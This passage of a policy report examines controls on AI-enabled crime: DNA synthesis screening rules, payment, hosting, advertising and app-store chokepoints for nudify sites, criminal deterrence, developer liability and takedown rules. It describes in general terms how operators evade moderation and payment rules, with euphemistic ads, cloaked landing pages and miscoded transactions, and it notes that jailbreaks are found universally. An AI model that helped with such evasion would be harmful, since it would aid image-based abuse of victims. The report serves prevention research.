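Following up on a refusal matters as much as the refusal itself. A customer whose order is merely cancelled can try another supplier, but if the supplier reports the order and somebody follows up quickly, one careful company can protect against the failings of the others. This is easier for DNA suppliers than for AI companies, because DNA suppliers get far fewer suspicious requests and usually have a delivery address.

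Sentinel Bio also wants enough secrecy that an offender can't tell which suppliers are likely to let an order through. This secrecy is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge progress. Testers can publish the overall failure rate without naming the companies that failed, as long as somebody with the power to act gets the names.

### Which rules bind in late 2026

In December 2026, DNA screening is still largely voluntary in the United States, the EU and the UK.

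| | Main instrument | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Issued 5 November 2026; full force in October 2027 |
| EU | Proposed Biotech Act | Suppliers of specified biotechnology products and benchtop machines | Not yet in application |
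| UK | Government screening guidance | Suppliers and users who choose to follow it | Guidance, without a legal duty to screen |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that also made screening a condition of federal research money. Under that framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now verify the screening services, and that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

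According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, approved suppliers must send orders to a verified screening service, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must also block any job that a verified service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This rule matters because a laboratory with its own machine no longer needs to send each order to a commercial supplier.

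The penalties fall mainly on the buyer. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to control their purchasing. The penalties have no effect on a private buyer who doesn't want a federal grant, such as the lone weapon maker in the crime script.

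NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sees this as the policy's main weakness. Suppliers with both kinds of customer may well screen everyone, since running two systems would be a nuisance. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do. This helps explain why American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the letter, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed. The AI companies would benefit too, since screening would reduce how much depends on their models' refusals.

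Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is, and directs NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences. A law would also be more durable than the present policy, which a future president can rewrite.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方 [Wang Fang], 2026) summarises the reactions that *Science* collected. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. Esvelt expected the policy to make misuse harder and hoped it would lead companies to screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening only one measure among many, and wanted more spending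 on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act in December 2025. The act would make screening compulsory and, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026), require suppliers to verify who their customers are and why they need the products. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the duties would extend to benchtop machines. The proposal's text, published by the Council of the European Union, calls existing national rules on screening "divergent or absent".

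The Act also includes, among other things, incentives for drug companies. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) shows that ministers were still arguing over these in June. PharmaSource's *The European Biotech Act explained* forecast adoption in late 2026 or 2027 and application in 2027 or 2028. A dispute over drug monopolies could therefore delay DNA screening, even if nobody objects to the screening.

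The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* addresses both buyers and suppliers. Such guidance can help suppliers screen well if they are willing to, but it doesn't give unwilling suppliers a new reason to start.

The US market may have some influence on screening abroad before European law does. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to that market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. A European company that wants to sell to American universities will have to meet the American standard regardless of EU law, and may find it easiest to apply that standard to all its customers. Companies that don't sell to those universities won't face this pressure.

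## Payment, hosting, advertising and app-store controls

Someone who runs a nudify site needs a domain name, a server, a way to take money and a way to reach customers, and he mostly gets them from ordinary companies. These companies are intermediaries, firms whose services an offender needs, and they can drop him as a customer. He can replace some of them in an afternoon, but others may take weeks.

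### How to find an online chokepoint

The method comes from research on spam, the bulk email that advertises goods such as fake Viagra and pirated software. An analyst lists every service the seller buys between the advertisement and the customer's payment, counts the suppliers at each step, and checks how quickly the seller could replace each one. Savage (2013), a computer scientist who worked on the spam studies, looks for the resources that matter most to profit and are the most expensive to switch. His team traced these resources by posing as customers on a large scale.

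How hard a supplier is to replace matters as well as how many suppliers there are, because a seller can depend on one company and still leave it easily. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, note that a spammer can replace a suspended domain name within minutes for a few dollars. Replacing a bank can take weeks. Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds, and a merchant may lose that money if the bank drops them.

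Suppose a site takes in $10,000 a day. Losing its domain name would interrupt sales for a few minutes, while losing its bank for three weeks would cost it $210,000 in sales, and the bank might also keep a reserve of up to $180,000. Domain names would therefore be a poor place to intervene even if the market for them were as concentrated as banking, with one company selling most of them.

### What happened when banks closed spammers' accounts

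The Click Trajectories project, published in 2011, applied this method to the whole spam trade. The researchers made 76 card purchases from advertised sites and worked with the bank that issued their cards to identify the banks that received the money. Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods that spam advertised. A single registrar had sold almost 40% of the advertised domain names, but this concentration didn't matter much because new domain names were cheap.

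McCoy and colleagues followed 25 online pharmacy businesses and 15 sellers of pirated software for about two years. They tried to place 676 orders, and 429 went through. Meanwhile, companies whose brands the sellers were abusing had begun making their own test purchases and complaining to the card networks. The network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or pay a fine. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account at that bank disappeared within 30 days.

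The researchers compared what happened after accounts went out of use, with and without a complaint.

| Next purchase from the same seller | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| Failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks. The bottom row shows a much weaker effect, and it combines software sellers and pharmacies, whose results differed. Among software sellers, purchases failed after 6 of 16 accounts with complaints (38%), against 8 of 44 without (18%). Among pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 (13%) and 26 of 141 (18%), so complaints didn't make a pharmacy any more likely to stop taking orders.

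McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked better because it went after every seller and then every new account. Sixteen accounts is a small sample, and a Latvian bank that several of the sellers used collapsed about the same time. But the sellers blamed payment problems. One told its partners that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", meaning pirated software.

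Forcing a seller to move can also damage his business without closing it. In Savage's breakdown of such a business, direct costs take 70.8% of revenue and indirect costs 12.8%, leaving a profit of 16.3%. If the indirect costs stay fixed, a seller who loses 56% of his sales makes no profit.

The surviving sellers adapted. Two software sellers dropped the complaining company's products, so it had no grounds to complain, and kept selling everyone else's. Pharmacies disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries, and the share of their transactions with the wrong category code rose from about 10% at the start of the study to almost 70% by the end. One software seller ran its payments through a car-hire firm in Spain. Some pharmacies demanded photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, but this also drove away real customers. One of their advertisers complained that only about a tenth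 of his orders were being completed.

Some software sellers tried PayPal and Bitcoin without success. Their customers could shop elsewhere if paying was inconvenient, but an extortion group's victims can't, so we can infer little about ransom payments from this evidence. The evidence is also old, and buying cryptocurrency with a card is far easier now than in 2012.

### Who supplies the nudification trade

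In July 2025 the researcher Santiago Lakatos, working with the publication Indicator, reviewed 85 nudify sites and estimated that together they took in up to $36 million a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 sites, which together received about 40 million unique visitors a month. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, served 58% of them, and Namecheap had registered 36% of the domain names. The institute found no sign that these companies knew what they were supporting.

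The two studies' traffic figures can't show how fast the trade is growing. Indicator counted just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, while the institute's top ten averaged about 54 million a month that winter. But the institute also included face-swap and photo-editing tools that lacked safeguards, and many of their users presumably had innocent purposes.

Sites that publish finished images rely on similar companies. Bot Mutiny's *Cloudflare, Google Serve Deepfake Abuse Sites* (2026) reports on a study of 88 such sites, in which Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale found that Cloudflare, Google, Namecheap, WordPress and Proton's email service were the dominant providers. Google replied that it couldn't investigate without the domain names. Researchers have good reason not to publish them, but could send them privately to the companies.

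Of the 88 sites in Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), only 38 were dedicated to sexual deepfakes. A company like Cloudflare can drop a whole site but can't remove one picture from it, so this layer suits those 38 sites better than the other 50, where it would also affect other content.

There are also fewer operators than sites. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) traced four of the best-known nudify services to one loosely affiliated network. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 sites and found at least 12 groups of domains that shared the same browser icon, a sign of common ownership. In one group, nine domains led to a single internet address, so a registrar that suspended one of them would barely inconvenience the operator.

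Some operators also spread their business across countries. One of the busiest sites has companies registered in England and Belize and terms of service under Estonian law, and the company that collects the money is separate from the one that provides the service.

### How the sites take money

Many of the institute's 181 sites display the names of ordinary payment firms, including Square on 39, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. A firm's name on a page doesn't prove that the site has an account with it. The researchers followed the payment pages and found that some "pay by card" buttons led to a service that converted the payment into cryptocurrency. The customer sees a familiar checkout, but the card company may never learn what the customer bought.

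At least four of the 28 sites took Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy inside the messaging app through Apple or Google. One site with over a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies and recruited "dealers", who took customers' money through personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and Revolut and passed it on. The site advertised that dealers could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

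These arrangements suggest that the payment firms' rules already have some effect, since nobody would pay dealers if an ordinary card account were easy to keep. The arrangements also make the trade harder to map. The spam researchers identified the banks by making purchases, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue decided it couldn't justify giving money to nudify operators, so its report doesn't show how many banks process the operators' payments. Card networks and police could make test purchases, using a photograph of a person who doesn't exist.

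Payment controls affect the teenager in the crime script only if the operator loses enough money to stop offering free images or close. Most sites give away between one and five images before they charge, and that may be all he wants.

### Advertisements, search and app stores

Traffic figures show where customers come from. The institute's top ten sites received 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026.

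| Source of visit | Share |
|---|---|
| Typed address or bookmark | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25% |
| Links from other websites | 16% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertising | 2.7% |

Search engines sent the sites about nine times as many visitors as display advertising did, although campaigners have put a lot of pressure on advertising. Some of the people who typed in a site's address had probably seen an advert first, so display advertising's 2.7% share of visits understates its effect. Even so, an advertising ban would not affect most of the traffic, and removing the sites from search results would probably reduce traffic more.

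Enforcement on advertising has been poor. Indicator found more than 25,000 adverts for nudifiers on Meta's platforms in 2025. *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report by Patane for the research firm Graphika, describes how the advertisers adjusted to moderation by replacing words like "undress" with "spicy" or "naughty" and covering parts of the picture with emojis. In one case, 20 Facebook pages advertised ten domains with slightly different spellings, all leading to identical-looking sites. Some domains contained instructions to show a harmless page to automated checkers and the real one to people.

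Other promoters, who earn a commission on the customers they bring in, planted PDFs full of search terms on government and university websites. On X, a network of about 45,000 accounts posted over 74,000 messages for one service in eleven months. Each account posted fewer than two messages on average, so suspending any one of them achieved almost nothing. But every message followed one of 16 templates and linked to the same service, so X could have blocked messages by template or link instead.

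App stores are a better chokepoint, because most phone users get their apps from Apple or Google. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reported 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store that could undress women in photographs. Together the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, though many people surely used them for other things. The stores removed most of the apps. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found nudify apps in March, but by June the same searches returned nothing.

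Searching app descriptions for the word "nudify" is quick and targets the whole category rather than one app. It misses photo editors and face-swap apps that avoid the word but will do the same job. To catch those, the store has to test what each app does with a photograph, which takes more work.

### Civitai and its card processor

Civitai is a site where people share image models, including small add-ons that teach a model to reproduce a particular person's face. In May 2025, its card payment processor put pressure on the site. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai first banned several kinds of fetish content, stopped people earning money from likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find.

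Civitai's card processor left anyway, a day early, according to the site's notice *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), which promised users payment by cryptocurrency and bank transfer within a week. Later that month, Civitai banned models of real people. It said the ban was required to continue talks with specialist payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe, so payments weren't the only cause of the ban, but they seem to have determined its timing.

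Tensor.Art, a similar site with a feature for copying models over from Civitai, was an obvious alternative for Civitai's users. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July Tensor.Art restricted pornographic and celebrity models and turned off the copying feature, also because of payment firms.

By October Civitai had adapted to the rules. It announced a separate site that takes cards and excludes sexual content, while the original site kept its adult content and charged for it in a different in-house currency (Civitai, 2025). Users could also find models elsewhere. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an AI Forensics test of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a much larger model-sharing site. Seven of them undressed a woman when plainly asked to. Nobody can recall a model that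 people have already downloaded, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue notes that people who run one on their own computers need no payment or commercial service.

Civitai gave way because it had a large business besides AI models of real people and wanted to keep it. A nudify site has nothing else to sell, so a bank's warning gives it a reason to hide rather than reform. The campaign against software pirates, which took persistent complaints against every seller, is a better guide to dealing with such sites.

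### Comparing the controls

| Control | In its favour | Cost to lawful users | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Slow and expensive to replace; reduces the operator's income | High if the rule covers all adult work | Cards that feed into cryptocurrency; dealers; false category codes |
| Hosting and delivery | A few companies serve most sites | Low for dedicated sites, higher for mixed ones | Mirror sites with the same icon or support address |
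| Domain names | Fast | Low | New spellings within hours |
| Sign-in tools | Fast; one company serves many sites | Very low | Sites switch to email log-in |
| Advertising | Reaches people who weren't looking | Low | Euphemisms; disguised landing pages |
| App stores | Two companies cover most phones | Some, for makers of ordinary photo editors | The same function under a neutral name |

The controls that can be applied quickly are mostly the ones that operators can undo most quickly. They are still worth using because they require few resources, and an operator who has to replace his domain, host and sign-in tool in the same week will lose some customers. If he loses only one of these each month, he can easily replace it.

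Companies should track operators rather than domains, just as AI companies should track offenders rather than accounts. A useful record would show how many days each operator went without a working card checkout, and whether their visitors came back. An earlier study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found adverts that used the names of defunct tools to attract people searching for them, so a closed site's customers may soon move to another. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing sexual deepfakes, shut down in 2025, but visits to Indicator's ten leading nudifiers were 4% higher that October than six months before.

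### Private firms as censors

Many people object that card companies should not decide what anyone may publish. This objection gets stronger as the control becomes more effective. A payment network is a good chokepoint because merchants can hardly do without it, which also means that a merchant it drops unfairly has no good alternative.

There is plenty of evidence that payment firms overreach. A spokesman for the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, told 404 Media that nearly a quarter of the adult workers and businesses in its survey had reported a ban from Stripe. The coalition is an interested party, but other cases also suggest overreach. 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries* describes a site that banned drawings and costumes of humanlike animals because payment firms had classed some of them as simulated bestiality. Civitai's first concessions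 included restrictions on fetish content that did not involve real people.

Dropped merchants also get little explanation. Chase's *Payment Brand Protection Programs Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) says that the bank tells merchants which contract clause they broke, but not what they did to break it. Card processors check new applicants against a shared list, so one bank's mistake can hurt a merchant's application to another.

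The rule can be much narrower than the ones that caused these complaints, which partly answers them. A service that exists to undress people in uploaded photographs has very few lawful customers, and a bank can refuse it without taking any view on pornography. This again meets Clarke's first condition, that a measure should aim at a highly specific form of crime.

Courts and regulators also have some influence over these firms. In July 2026 a US judge ruled that Visa must face claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub (McGrady, *Court*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Nuvei Case Turns Chargebacks Into an FTC Warning Sign* (2026) describes two cases in which the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has increased the legal risk processors face over what they know about their merchants. But liability can make overreach worse, because a bank earns little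 from any one small merchant and could lose a great deal by keeping the wrong one.

American regulators have also put pressure on banks that turn away lawful businesses. *Adult Creators Are Still Losing Bank Accounts* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that a 2025 executive order told regulators to examine these banks, and that a preliminary review found restrictions on lawful businesses at all nine of the largest national banks. Adult performers have continued to lose accounts, although one bank denied that a customer's profession was the reason.

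The narrow rule addresses the objection to what firms block, but not the objection to how they decide. A merchant should be told what he is accused of selling and be able to appeal to somebody outside the bank. This need not expose the bank's undercover buyers, because the bank can tell a merchant that his site undresses people in photographs without saying which customer found out. Banks may worry about exposure because the pharmacies in McCoy and colleagues' study refused cards and addresses that they suspected.

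## Criminal penalties and civil liability

A bank that keeps a nudify site as a customer may later face fines from a card network or damages in court. The law can also hold the person who posted the image responsible, or the company whose model made it. Criminal penalties have to deter the offender, so their effect depends on what he expects to happen to him. Company liability can work even if the offender has never heard of it, provided the company responds by improving its filters, checking its customers or removing images faster.

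### Certainty and severity

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Nagin reviews the evidence on whether the threat of punishment prevents crime. He discards most of the older research on prison because it couldn't separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment. He finds five studies convincing.

| Threat | Effect |
|---|---|
| Short jail terms for people who don't pay court fines (a randomised trial) | Substantially more people paid |
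| 25 years or more for a third serious offence, in California | Arrest rates about 20% lower |
| Much longer federal sentences for gun crime, in Richmond, Virginia | None apparent |
| Adult courts from the age of 18, in Florida | A very small fall, not statistically significant |
| Adult courts from the age of majority, in a national survey of young men | No convincing change in the crimes they reported |

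The most effective threat was a mild punishment that was almost certain to follow. Nagin concludes that adding years to an already long sentence deters little crime, possibly none, and that the likelihood of getting caught matters more than the punishment. People who are arrested can lose their jobs, their friends and their families' good opinion before they see a judge. Teenagers can lose a lot this way, even if a court would be lenient with them.

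The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary for policymakers, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than punishment. Nagin is more careful, saying that getting caught has to lead to something unpleasant, though not necessarily draconian.

Suppose 100,000 people post sexual deepfakes in a year, and courts send 100 of them to prison for two years each. The average poster faces an expected sentence of about 18 hours. Doubling the sentence to four years adds another 18 hours. Imprisoning 1,000 people for two years each, instead of 100, raises the expected sentence to about a week and makes a poster much more likely to know of somebody who went to prison.

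These studies cover unpaid fines, gun crime and ordinary offending by young people, so they are only indirect evidence about AI misuse. They probably apply well to a teenager using a nudify app. They offer less hope of deterring an extortion group in a country that won't extradite its members, because lawmakers elsewhere can easily raise the sentence but can do little to make an arrest more likely.

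### Prosecutions under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI forgeries. In the deepfake script, it therefore applies when the offender shares the image or threatens to, but not when he makes it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that almost every state has its own deepfake offences.

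The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on his phone, so a refusal from any one of them would hardly have slowed him down.

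In September 2026 a judge sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison. The sentence is a poor guide to what other offenders can expect, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene material about children. His case also offers little support for deterrence. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that he kept harassing his victims after local police had arrested and released him. Prison will stop him while he is held there, an effect Nagin calls incapacitation.

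Strahler was not hard to find, because his victims included former partners and he telephoned them, but anonymous posters take longer to trace. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* describes charges brought in May 2026 against two men who allegedly posted pornographic deepfakes of about 140 women between them. Prosecutors say one man's albums drew millions of views in the year before his arrest. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted.

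Police have also worked across borders to go after websites. Italian police told American investigators about CFAKE.com, which published hundreds of thousands of sexual forgeries of famous women. The Americans gathered evidence and passed it to France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's *United States, Italy and France* (2026) explains that the treaty lets police in one country ask another to preserve digital evidence quickly, before somebody deletes it. French police arrested a suspect in Nice in June 2026 and seized cryptocurrency, while the Americans seized two domains, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

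Two more operations followed in the autumn. Cole (2026) reports in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that the Manhattan district attorney used a 2023 state law to seize sites with deepfakes of about 1,200 people. Johnson (2026) reports in *FBI, French authorities seize deepfake CSAM-for-sale websites* that the FBI and French police seized two sites in October and arrested a suspected administrator, aged 25.

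Arrests are probably worth more than domain seizures. A site's owner can easily replace a domain but can't easily run the site from jail, and one administrator may serve thousands of offenders. The jail sentence need not be long. The Ukrainian developer of OnlyFake, an AI service for forging identity documents, spent a year in jail, which a Manhattan judge called sufficient, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

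These cases don't show how many people stopped posting, and the number of prosecutions is as hard to interpret as the number of bans. Estimating the chance of getting caught also requires knowing the number of offenders.

AI companies can affect the chance that offenders are caught. Techdirt reports that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. Logs and reports increase the risk to offenders more than adding a year to the maximum sentence would. They don't help against someone who runs an open-weight model at home, at least until he posts the result.

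### Why it is hard to make a developer pay

Someone who sues an AI developer over a user's crime must show that the model caused their injury, that the company should have foreseen it, and that the user's choice to commit the crime doesn't relieve the company of responsibility.

*Causation* usually means that the harm would not have happened without the company's fault. Let *a* and *b* again be the success rates with the model and with the next best means. If AI never makes an offender fail, the share of successful users who needed it is

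(*a* − *b*) / *a*

A civil court normally asks whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. On these figures alone, a victim meets that standard only if *a* is more than twice *b*. The pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was a ratio of about 1.4, which gives a probability of 29%. The ratio of 4.16 in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based study would give 76%, but it measures accuracy on biology problems, not completed crimes.

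The answer also depends on what an app is compared with. Any one nudify app adds little when others are easy to find online, so its operator can argue that its carelessness made no difference because its competitors were just as careless. If courts accept that argument from every operator, none of them will have to pay damages.

Victims of deepfakes often can't tell which website to sue. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, says it is almost impossible to work out which website made a given image. Grok's public replies in January were an exception, since anyone could see that the images came from Grok.

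*Foreseeability* is easier to show than it used to be. Developers test whether their models will help with weapons and hacking, and publish reports on the criminals they catch, so they can hardly claim that they didn't foresee misuse. But if these records can be used against a company, it may have a reason to test less and write less down. A legislature can prevent that by making the tests compulsory.

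Traditionally, a careless company isn't liable to the victim if a criminal's act came between its carelessness and the harm. American courts recognise an exception when the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who hands out keys to strangers can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. Whether an AI developer resembles the locksmith depends on how specific the model's help was. The comparison fits a model that undresses a stranger in an image on request much better than one that writes ordinary code for a man who turns out to be an extortionist. Techdirt reports that in July 2026 xAI, which was being sued over Grok's images, sued a user over such images. That suit fits the traditional view that the user is to blame.

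### The suits against OpenAI and the nudify sites

State governments can avoid some of these obstacles by accusing a company of misleading its customers, because they then usually don't have to prove that the product caused a particular injury. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June, as Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages.

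The complaints include claims that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage violence, but much of the harm they describe, such as delusions and suicide, is to the users themselves, so they only partly test liability for crimes against other people. A company could also respond to such a suit by changing its advertising without changing its filters.

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney Chiu's office sued a different kind of company: the operators of 16 nudify sites, which have hardly any lawful use. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, interviewed Chiu eighteen months later. By then two defendants had settled, and the city expected at least three others to lose by default because they hadn't responded. It was still trying to deliver the court papers to one man. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

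That is a real result for one city's lawyers, but a site that blocks Californians still serves everyone else, and some Californians will disguise their location. In these cases, finding the defendants was harder than proving that they had done something wrong.

### Banning the product

A ban lets a regulator act before anyone gets hurt, and without tracing an image back to the app that made it. In *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes* (2025), Fiorinelli and Zucca complained that neither European cybercrime law nor the EU's AI Act directly addressed the criminal misuse of generative AI. They looked instead to new offences and to duties on developers to reduce misuse. The EU has since filled part of the gap. Its ban on nudification apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification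 apps starts applying* (2026).

It is too early to know how well the ban works. Large companies will probably comply, because breaking one of the AI Act's bans carries the Act's highest fines, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. An operator with companies in three countries and a dozen domain names has less to fear. The ban may affect him more by giving app stores, hosts and banks a clear legal reason to drop him.

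Minnesota has passed a similar ban, and xAI has asked a court to block it as unconstitutional. Mike Masnick of Techdirt despises nudify apps but thinks xAI is right about the law, which he calls "ridiculously overbroad". A broad definition can cover ordinary photo editors, but a narrow one is easier to avoid. Cole describes a wave of images on X that give women more revealing clothes or altered bodies without making them fully nude, and a ban that mentions only nudity could miss many of these.

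### Chip cards

The case for making an intermediary pay is that it may be able to prevent the crime more cheaply than anyone else, but has no reason to do so while somebody else bears the loss. American card payments are a good test of this argument. Criminals could copy a card's magnetic stripe and use the copy in a shop. A chip is much harder to copy, but shops had to buy new terminals to read it, while the bank that issued the card usually covered the fraud.

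In October 2015 the card networks changed the rule so that the cost of counterfeit card fraud in shops fell on whichever side had not adopted chips. Visa counted about 392,000 American shops and other locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.7 million in 2019. Visa also reported that merchants that had adopted chips had 87% less counterfeit fraud in March 2019 than in September 2015.

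The technology had been available for years, but American shops installed it in large numbers only around the time they became liable. This is good evidence that liability can get a defence installed. However, the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) shows that total fraud did not fall at first.

| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
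| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because people were shopping online more. If remote fraud would otherwise have grown by 15%, the extra rise was $0.66 billion, or 86% of the in-person decline. If it would have grown by 25%, the extra rise was 42% of the decline. One year of data isn't enough to tell which growth rate is closer to the truth.

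Online merchants already bore the cost of most fraud on their own sites, but the fraud still grew. They had an incentive to prevent it but no defence as cheap and effective as the chip in payment cards. If a court made AI developers liable for jailbreaks, developers too could have an incentive without an adequate defence, since the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

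### Refunds for scam victims in Britain

The British change is closer to AI misuse because it concerns people whom criminals have deceived, sometimes using AI. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most customers who are tricked into sending money to a criminal's UK account. The victim's bank and the receiving bank each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a strong reason to find out who its customers are.

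Victims are clearly better off. Early figures from the Payment Systems Regulator showed that they got back nearly nine-tenths of the money lost in cases the rules covered. But a refund takes nothing from the criminal, so the number of scams is a better test of prevention.

The evidence here is mixed. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported 8% fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose by 12%, to £257.5 million. The average loss per case rose by about 22%. The fall in cases may owe little to the new rule, since cases had already dropped by a fifth in 2024, when the rule applied for less than three months. There is also no comparison group of British banks without the rule. Some customers may take less care if they expect a refund.

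The scheme also takes no money for refunds from online platforms, though they may be best placed to stop many of these scams. UK Finance says about two-thirds of cases begin online, often on social media. A bank sees only the payment, and by then the victim may be determined to send it.

A lawsuit against an AI company is slow and uncertain compared with these two schemes. Banks and card networks record each reported loss and divide it under a fixed rule, usually without going to court. The same parties face thousands of small losses a year, so they soon learn whether a new defence pays for itself. Liability for AI misuse would work most like this where harm is frequent and traceable, as in attacks through stolen API keys. The provider usually bills the customer for that use, even though it can see the unusual traffic.

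### The 48-hour rule and over-blocking

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. According to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), this applies to websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, and each violation can cost $53,088. The FTC (2026), which enforces this requirement, has set up a website where victims can report platforms that don't comply.

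The FTC began with nudify websites. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) describes letters in which the FTC threatened the sites with legal action and treated them as platforms that must accept removal requests. That requirement suits a site with a public gallery much better than one that gives each customer a private picture. Removing a picture from a gallery also doesn't remove copies that its maker has already sent to classmates.

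Cole reports that free-speech advocates worry people will use the rule to get lawful material removed, and the incentives suggest they are right. In the earlier formula for filters, blocking is worthwhile when the chance of harm exceeds *C*/(*H* + *C*). For a platform under this law, *H* is the expected penalty for leaving an unlawful image up, and *C* is the loss from removing a lawful one. Suppose losing a lawful post costs the platform $1. If a full fine were certain, the platform would minimise its expected loss by removing anything with more than a 0.002% chance of being unlawful. If the FTC fined one failure in a thousand, the threshold would be about 2%. In both cases the platform has reason to remove a great deal of lawful material, because the user who posted it bears most of the loss.

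A legislature can reduce the problem by penalising bad-faith requests and giving users a quick appeal. It can also fine platforms for a pattern of failures instead of for each image, so that they would have less to fear from an honest mistake.

Pressure on platforms can also hinder prosecutions. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025) argues that an FTC settlement with a large pornography company will let people accused of child abuse offences go free. In American law, police generally need a warrant to search someone's files, but a company can search its own service voluntarily and report what it finds. If the government orders the search, a defendant can argue that the company was acting for the police and that the court should exclude the evidence. A legislature that wants both more searches and more convictions therefore has to word its laws carefully.

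### Firms that cannot pay

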